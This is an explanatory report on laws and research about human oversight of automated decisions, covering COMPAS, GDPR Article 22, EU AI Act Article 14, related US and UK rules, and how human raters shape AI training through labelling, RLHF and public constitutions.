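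Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify the role they want the human to play or, failing that, require the people who design and use the system to specify it. If an automated truck needs an alert driver at the wheel, everyone involved should know whether the driver is there to handle emergencies, to preserve a job or to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues doubt that many designers will admit that the driver is there to take the blame.

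## How guidelines and laws came to require human involvement

Lawmakers began to require human involvement in decisions decades before today's AI. In 1978 France banned its courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. The rule for public authorities and companies was weaker. They could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The European Community adopted the weaker rule in its 1995 data protection directive, and lawyers have disagreed since then about what "only" means.

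The idea of requiring human involvement spread in the 2010s, when governments bought algorithms to help decide who gets bail, which families to investigate for neglect and who qualifies for benefits. Green (2022) explains its appeal in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Algorithms are expected to be consistent and officials can consider each person's circumstances, so a law that allows an algorithm but keeps an official involved seems to provide both consistency and individual attention.

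### A risk score in the courtroom

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016 by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

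Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same for black and white defendants, because about the same share of each group with that score reoffended. Both sides' figures were broadly right. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 defendants in one group reoffend, and 300 of every 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the 700 who don't reoffend.

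Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and that is a reason to involve people. The choice belongs to whoever decides that the courts should use the program, not to the judge at sentencing, who sees one defendant at a time and cannot observe an error rate.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the appeal of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sent to prison for six years after citing his COMPAS score, among other things. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The court nevertheless upheld the sentence. It let judges keep considering the scores, largely because a judge still made the final decision, but it said a score could not determine the sentence. It also ordered written warnings in the reports that judges receive, including one that studies had raised concerns about how COMPAS classified minority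 offenders.

### Control over weapons

The debate on autonomous weapons made the adjective "meaningful" popular. Article 36, a British campaign group, called in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It argued that a soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding what he is shooting at, is not exercising control.

Governments took up the subject in Geneva the following year, under the UN convention that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. They could not agree on "meaningful human control". The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could allow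 a commander to decide beforehand where and when to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

The negotiators' later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines both sides' terms but leaves open what each context requires. Their mandate, which ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, let them draft elements of an agreement but not adopt one. In late 2026, thirteen years after Article 36 made its proposal, no treaty in force specifically required human control over autonomous weapons.

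### The 2019 guidelines

The European Commission's expert group moved faster because its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* were not binding. In April 2019 the group listed seven requirements, putting human agency and oversight first, ahead of technical robustness, privacy and fairness. It also proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, a trade-off often overlooked in later debate.

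The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act turned much of this list into draft law. It described human oversight, along with other mechanisms, as "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. But Green notes that policymakers who invoke rights and dignity to support human oversight rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. When they cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

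### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a woman who applies for a €10,000 loan has a strong claim to protection if no clerk sees her file.

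Her right has exceptions. A bank may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the bank must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often allows a decision to be made without a human, as long as she can reach one afterwards.

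The word "solely" also gives the bank an incentive to involve a clerk in the refusal, because Article 22 then no longer applies and the applicant loses the specific rights that come with it. She could have less protection if a clerk glances at her file for ten seconds than if no clerk sees it.

Regulators have tried to prevent this by reading "solely" broadly. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted jointly in 2018 warn companies against fabricating human involvement and say a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch regulator, equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance that followed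 in July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out. A clerk in the Netherlands would therefore have to consider why the applicant's wages stopped.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, gave it a credit score for OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA provided the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

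SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as having made a decision. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the judges saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 in this way. They held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

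The judges did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance, so the ruling rests on how lenders behaved, whatever their procedures were. This is its most useful feature, because a lender whose staff depart from the score once in a thousand files will struggle to show that a human decided.

The judgment concerns scores that one company supplies to another, so it doesn't directly cover a bank that builds its own model, but similar reasoning would fit that case. The EDPS suggests that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and set up effective oversight. It offers this as practical advice and says it is not interpreting the law.

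### Article 14, item by item

While Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including models that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes the stated aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.

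Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider may build them into the product or identify measures for the deployer, in this case the bank, to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the person in charge of oversight to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
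- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

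These five items describe an overseer's role. None requires a human to approve a decision before it takes effect, so a bank could comply by giving its clerk a workable veto. The Act does require humans in the loop, in the strict sense, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

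The item on automation bias requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a clerk who is aware of it can still give in to it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and it doesn't require the bank to find out what share its reviewers do catch.

Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the person in the loop is or how to do the job. The first complaint is overstated, since the bank has to choose someone and Article 26 describes what kind of person. Her complaint about how to do the job is stronger. She also argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system, and formal authority does little to help a clerk in that position.

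These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the law took effect on 27 July and delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, it delayed them to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

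### Britain, Arizona and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced it in the UK's version of the GDPR, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, older guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, still describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

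Article 22A writes into law a test that EU regulators had to infer from the word "solely". A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, to what extent the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Parliament's definition is stricter than the word "solely" alone, but British companies now have less reason to put a human in the loop, because they may take significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds. Tighter conditions apply if a company uses sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin. The company must tell people about the decision, hear their objections, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. A British bank could therefore let its model refuse the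 loan and involve a clerk only if the applicant complains.

Arizona took the opposite course for health insurance. Under HB 2175, which the legislature passed in 2025, an insurer's medical director must individually review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a language model, a scoring rule or a nurse. The law requires a human in the loop only for denials, so insurers can still approve treatment automatically, which patients seldom object to. But the director's signature on a denial doesn't show whether the director exercised independent judgment. To check, a regulator would need to know at least how many files the director signs in an hour.

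California's 2026 law on dismissals targets employers who let AI alone decide whom to fire. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied *primarily* on one, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The second requirement matters more, because a manager could comply with a ban on AI-only firing by adopting the software's decision as her own. Having to collect other evidence would at least give her something to compare that decision with.

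### Green's objection

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about two disputed kinds of American risk assessment. He found three approaches. Some policies, like the GDPR, restrict decisions that are solely automated. Others require that an official keep discretion over the outcome, as Canada does by requiring a human to make the final decision with high-risk systems. Still others require the human contribution to be meaningful. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

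All three assume that people can supervise an algorithm. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that they cannot reliably do any of the jobs the policies give them. If he is right, the policies do more harm than good, because the promise of a reviewer removes the pressure to examine the algorithm. An agency that might have had to defend a faulty tool can instead say that a person makes the final decision. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, usually a junior employee. The Loomis ruling fits this account closely.

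Green proposes two stages of what he calls institutional oversight, rather than leaving algorithms unsupervised or banning them all. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision. It should not use one that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must show evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Second, the agency would publish the justification and wait for democratic review and approval before using the algorithm.

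Under Green's proposal, the Wisconsin authorities would have needed evidence that judges sentence better with COMPAS than without it before any court used a defendant's score. They might have found this impossible, partly because people disagree about what a better sentence is. Green could fairly answer that an agency shouldn't buy the program if it can't say what improvement would look like. Laboratory results also may not carry over to a busy court, and nobody can observe real oversight before a system is in use, so the authorities would have to run a small, closely monitored trial after justifying the program and before fully adopting it.

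He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular prediction. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to the manager who sets the bank's rules, and it supports giving more power to people who decide whether to use a system at all.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) identifies twelve narrower assumptions within the general assumption that people can supervise machines. The table pairs each with the EU provision that comes closest to addressing it. The pairings are this report's interpretation, not the EDPS's.

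| Mistaken assumption | Why it fails, according to the EDPS | Nearest EU provision |
|---|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions planned for it | Real conditions vary, as when road markings are missing | Article 14: understanding limits |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to hand them over | None directly |
| Automation leaves human judgement alone | Its output frames the choices | Article 14: automation bias |
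| A supervised decision is not automated | A reviewer may accept the output because a machine produced it | GDPR Article 22, on a broad reading |
| Reviewers have authority to decide | They fear the consequences or feel unqualified | Article 26: authority |
| Humans and machines do better together | Their weaknesses can combine | None |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Interfaces can be slow or unclear | Article 14: override and stop |
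| Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can inspire false confidence | Article 14 partly shares the assumption |
| Oversight makes up for a flawed system | Errors are subtle, and organisations may neglect testing | The Act's separate duties on data and accuracy |
| Reviewers know what to do | Their role is often undefined | Article 26: training |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Attention fades, and sudden takeovers go badly | Article 26, in part |
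| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Targets and company interests pull the other way | None |

On paper, EU law does better here than its critics suggest, because it covers the reviewer's authority, training and means to intervene. It includes little about how well the reviewer and the machine perform together, or about what the reviewer is trying to achieve. The gap over intentions is serious because the EDPS, following the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues, treats fitting intentions as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, and real freedom to act on it. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many files she closes may meet the other three conditions but lack fitting intentions.

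The EDPS considers human involvement "meaningful" only if it is active and improves the quality of decisions, whereas the legal tests mostly look at the reviewer's powers and conduct. A conscientious clerk who has time, information and authority but makes the bank's decisions worse would probably pass the legal tests and fail the EDPS's.

### What can be said for the rules

The best defence of Article 14 is that it is meant to supplement the Act's other requirements, which cover risk management, training data, accuracy and robustness. Its text directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after those requirements have been applied. Green's objection is strongest where a tool is lawful only because a human is involved, as in *Loomis* or under a narrow reading of "solely", and weaker where the provider must meet the other standards regardless of human oversight.

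People do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine while the AI Act was still a proposal mentions drivers who successfully took over from autonomous cars and child welfare experts who corrected bad advice. The researcher also accepts that oversight fails in many applications, and reports a new experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations. A handful of successes shows that oversight can work, but requiring it for every high-risk system assumes much more than that.

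Some defenders of the requirement would vary it with the risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić would put a human in the loop where immediate judgement can prevent harm, as in decisions about a patient's treatment, and have someone only monitor low-risk systems. They acknowledge that mandatory review causes delay, which can be dangerous in an emergency. Their scheme saves reviewers' time for serious cases, but it assumes that reviewers are effective in those cases, which Green disputes. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, addresses this problem more directly, arguing that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers within an organisation's governance.

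The rights to intervention and contest can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy, because they give the applicant someone who is legally obliged to listen to her. Even if reviewers seldom spot errors unprompted, that would be no reason to abolish an appeal in which she points the error out.

### Testing oversight, or organising it differently

The article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the AI Act should require randomised controlled trials in the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems, to test whether people can use an algorithm's advice when it is good and ignore or correct it when it is bad. At the bank, researchers could give clerks old applications with known outcomes, randomly attach sound recommendations to some and faulty ones to others, and compare what the clerks did. If the system showed biases that reviewers could not correct, the bank would not be allowed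 to use it in that form. Legislators did not include such trials in the Act, which is a pity, because a trial would cost little compared with the system and would answer the question that Article 14 leaves open.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, suggests that once a system is running, they keep track of how many errors reviewers detect and how often reviewers override the system. It also warns that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not go into production until the fault is fixed.

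Two other items on the checklist help to show whether a low override rate reflects a good model or inattentive reviewers. Organisations can plant known errors among the real cases, where this harms nobody, and record how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. They can also periodically test how reviewers decide without the system's help. If the bank's clerks miss most of the planted errors, their low override rate is not evidence that the model is good.

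Other proposals change the institution around the reviewer. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, recommends "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory that citizens can trust a government because its constitution guards against officials who may be incompetent or self-interested. An organisation would have to justify its use of the system and choice of oversight, and publish the results of tests on how well the oversight works. Overseers would serve limited terms and decide collectively, within a narrow mandate, and people affected could take them to court. For the bank, this might mean a small, rotating panel that examines patterns in loan refusals and reports to someone other than the head of lending.

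Laux concedes that this would not guarantee safe AI. The EDPS adds that distrust may achieve little where the organisation's norms are biased. It cites a Commission experiment on hiring and lending in which professionals tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Rotating panel members doesn't help much if every new member has learned the same priorities.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that both the AI Act and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. She says professionals develop expertise through dealing with other people, so their ability to oversee a system depends on those people too. A clerk who used to ask a colleague about a puzzling application may stop asking once a precise-looking score appears on the screen, and with fewer such conversations she gradually gets worse at judging the score. Banks wants professionals to keep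 consulting one another, including when they disagree, and to work with developers and the people affected by the decisions. She has not yet tested this theory, but it identifies a harm that a trial of clerks working alone would miss.

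## How human judgement enters AI systems through training

The laws and proposals above mostly concern people who oversee a system in use. By then, the people who labelled its training examples or compared its answers have already influenced it.

### Labelling

Suppose the bank wants to find letters from customers in hardship so that staff can treat those customers leniently. Employees read 2,000 old letters and mark each one "hardship" or "no hardship". A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the marks as closely as possible, and the bank then runs the model on letters that nobody has read.

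The employees have to decide whether a divorce or a gambling debt counts as hardship. If three of them read each letter and two think gambling debts don't count, the bank will typically store only the majority's answer. The model is then never trained on the third employee's opinion, and a customer with gambling debts can't know that anyone held it.

Labelling data is slow. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that data scientists spend about 80% of their time on data. Much of the research it covers therefore tries to train accurate models with as few labels as possible.

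### Active learning

Active learning saves labels by sending people only the examples that should improve the model most. At the bank, a common version would work like this:

1. Employees label a small batch, say 200 letters.
2. The model trains on the batch and estimates, for every other letter, the probability that it describes hardship.
3. The program selects the letters with estimates closest to 50%. A letter at 52% goes to an employee, while letters at 97% and 8% do not.
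4. Employees label the selected letters, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out or the accuracy stops improving.

This resembles deferral, except that the employee's label is used only to train the model, and the customer's letter may have been answered years ago.

Wu and colleagues list a 2019 system that recognises the same person in pictures from different cameras. With this kind of repeated labelling, its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 46% to 72%.

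Active learning does little about errors that the model makes confidently. If the bank's loan model has learned that a payment to an undertaker is a strong sign of default, it will score the widow's file with confidence, and the program won't send the file to anyone to check. Some letters that score near 50% are hard because they are badly written, but others are hard because people disagree about what hardship is. The program may therefore send employees the most contested letters and then store a single answer for each.

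### Learning from preferences

Labels suit tasks with a short list of possible answers. A chatbot can word a reply in countless ways, and few of them are simply right or wrong. People find it easier to say which of two replies is better, so chatbot developers collect comparisons. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

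1. The developer takes a model that has learned to continue text and trains it further on good sample replies.
2. This model writes two replies to the same question, and human raters pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a score.
3. The developer trains the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

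The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot for a joke about going bankrupt. Reply A tells one and reply B declines. Of 100 raters, 60 find the joke acceptable and prefer A, while 40 prefer B. The developer looks for the scores that make these choices most probable. The formula gives 0.6 for those scores, so r(A) − r(B) must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

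A gap of 0.41 can arise in different ways. All 100 raters may have been nearly indifferent, and slightly more of them happened to pick the joke. Or 60 may have found it mildly funny while 40, some of whom had been bankrupt themselves, found it cruel. The raters only chose between two replies, so the reward model ends up with the same gap in both cases.

### How a 60–40 split becomes one answer

If the developer trains the chatbot purely for reward, it will tell the joke every time, because every refusal lowers its average score. Xiao and colleagues point out that even a 51–49 majority leads to the same result, and they call this disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result as a theorem.

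To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its old one and averages it over the replies the new model gives. A number β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty, so the training aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

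Suppose the original chatbot told the joke half the time. Telling it every time would raise the average reward by 0.20, which is half the gap, and the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 1, the penalty of 0.69 outweighs the gain. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07, so the chatbot will almost always tell the joke.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a formula for the best compromise. In this example, the formula multiplies the original odds of telling the joke by (0.6/0.4) to the power 1/β. The table shows the outcome for two original chatbots.

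| Weight of the penalty (β) | Original chatbot told the joke 50% of the time | Original chatbot told the joke 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values the penalty does little for the 40 raters who disliked the joke. A heavier penalty would do more for them but would also preserve the original model's tendencies. In the last column, a chatbot with β at 1 tells the joke 14% of the time, although 60% of raters like it. Xiao and colleagues consider this another bias, because the original model acquired its tendencies before any rater compared its replies.

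These percentages assume that training reaches the ideal solution. Developers can stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues expect to soften the effect without removing it. Both groups also propose changing the penalty to favour varied replies. In tests on two small models, Xiao and colleagues' version cut the mismatch between the model's replies and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. Slocum and colleagues' version can in theory reproduce a 60–40 split exactly, but the quality of the replies suffered when they pushed it that far, so they settled on an intermediate setting.

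It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reproduce the split. When someone asks how to reduce inequality, a range of answers reflects public opinion better than the same answer for everyone. But a chatbot that tells the bankruptcy joke to a random 60% of customers doesn't protect those the joke would hurt, because it can't identify them. If a bank's staff disagreed about funeral payments and settled each case by lottery, the bank would treat similar customers differently. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, and Slocum and colleagues accept that siding with the majority removes errors in those cases.

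### Who the raters are

If the developer had asked a different 100 people about the joke, the split might have been 40–60, and the chatbot would decline nearly every time. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, particularly when opinion is nearly even.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies on gender-related subjects. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated replies 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more so than white participants.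 These group differences come from a regression on ordered ratings, so the percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating. If so, the gaps on the five-point scale are smaller than the percentages suggest.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside a group may rate content about it as more or less toxic than its members do. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than Asian raters to content about Asian people, but higher ratings than group members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A developer that relied on outsiders could thus let through remarks that hurt one group and delete harmless conversation within another.

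Background explains only part of the disagreement, though. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, so even raters in the same group, such as women or conservatives, disagreed a good deal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined several existing datasets and found that demographics predicted ratings of toxicity and politeness fairly well, but predicted little in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where each item had 123 ratings and alpha was only 0.24. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the raters hold a representative range of opinions about harm.

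Raters also can't choose a reply that nobody shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that the usual way of collecting comparisons misses some preferences. Ali and colleagues report that its survey of 15,000 people in five countries found far more variety among them than among 21 leading language models. If both replies to a question about divorce take the same liberal view, a rater with traditional views can only pick the better written one.

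Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on each group's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings wrote replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on white rather than Black participants' ratings. These effects are modest. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored the replies and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But the groups themselves judge emotional awareness differently, so a higher score partly means that a model's replies are closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware.

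### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve minority judgements is to train on every rating. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, using several ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority vote, a 53% larger reduction. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039.

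This is good evidence against majority voting, but weaker evidence that models need to learn the whole spread of opinion. Averaging the ratings, which also hides who disagreed, lowered toxicity by 0.229, about as much as keeping them all. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly largely because only about 15% of the replies had them. The experiment measured toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent minorities better.

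Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of raters explicit. Their program learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A website's moderators then specify a jury, for example one with six women and four Black members, and the program combines the predicted verdicts of raters who fit the description. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications. Somebody still has to pick the jury, but other people can see the choice and object to it.

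To choose such a jury, a developer needs personal details about its raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists datasets that record raters' age, religion or sexual orientation. One of them, an Indonesian hate speech dataset, records how raters voted for president. Raters may reasonably not want an employer to have that information.

Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries rated and wrote criteria for good replies to sensitive questions. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers, who work with OpenAI, made a full set of criteria that keeps such conflicts and a short set with up to four compatible criteria per question. They then had 982 people rank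 new replies. Both sets predicted an individual's choice between two replies a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs.

Leaving out the conflicts therefore made the short version almost no worse at predicting what the crowd prefers overall. This is expected, because a combined ranking has already averaged the conflicts away. The full version is more useful for understanding what the disagreement over polygyny is about.

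### Asking the public

A developer can instead write its values down. In Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic uses, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model replaces many of the human raters by judging replies against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices. But the company usually writes the list.

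Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults write a constitution. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive entries, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did.

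Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. A statement supported by 85% of each group scores 0.72 and just about qualifies, while one supported by 95% of one group and 70% of the other scores 0.67 and fails. The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes most subjects on which the groups differ, which are where a developer most needs guidance.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using Anthropic's and the other the public's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. But it reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three points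 for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

The experiment has gaps. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and left the model to settle conflicts between principles. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that their process offers no formal guarantees from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. It suggests treating the principles as candidates in an election with several winners. Some voting rules guarantee a third of the voters roughly a third of the winning principles, so the constitution would include contested principles that somebody would have to reconcile.

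OpenAI has asked for opinions on its Model Spec, a document it had already written to describe how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several sensitive questions, and a model ranked the same replies according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

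*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which agreed to amend its document and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such feedback. But the participants could only advise the company, so the process falls well short of the society in the loop that Rahwan proposed.

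*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that states that build their own models should set the principles, with a committee that keeps revising them in response to citizens. In a test of whether hostile participants could hijack the process, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens were malicious, provided that three-quarters of the committee seats went to people with good intentions. Selecting the committee is therefore the critical step, and even a stable constitution could be unfair.

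### The raters' working conditions

Freelancers and outsourced staff with little job security do much of the rating. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers who produce training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about it in four EU countries on 27 October 2026. Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow the workers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit videos of their faces. Scale AI did not immediately respond. According to taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs*, the authorities will probably take at least several months to reach a result.

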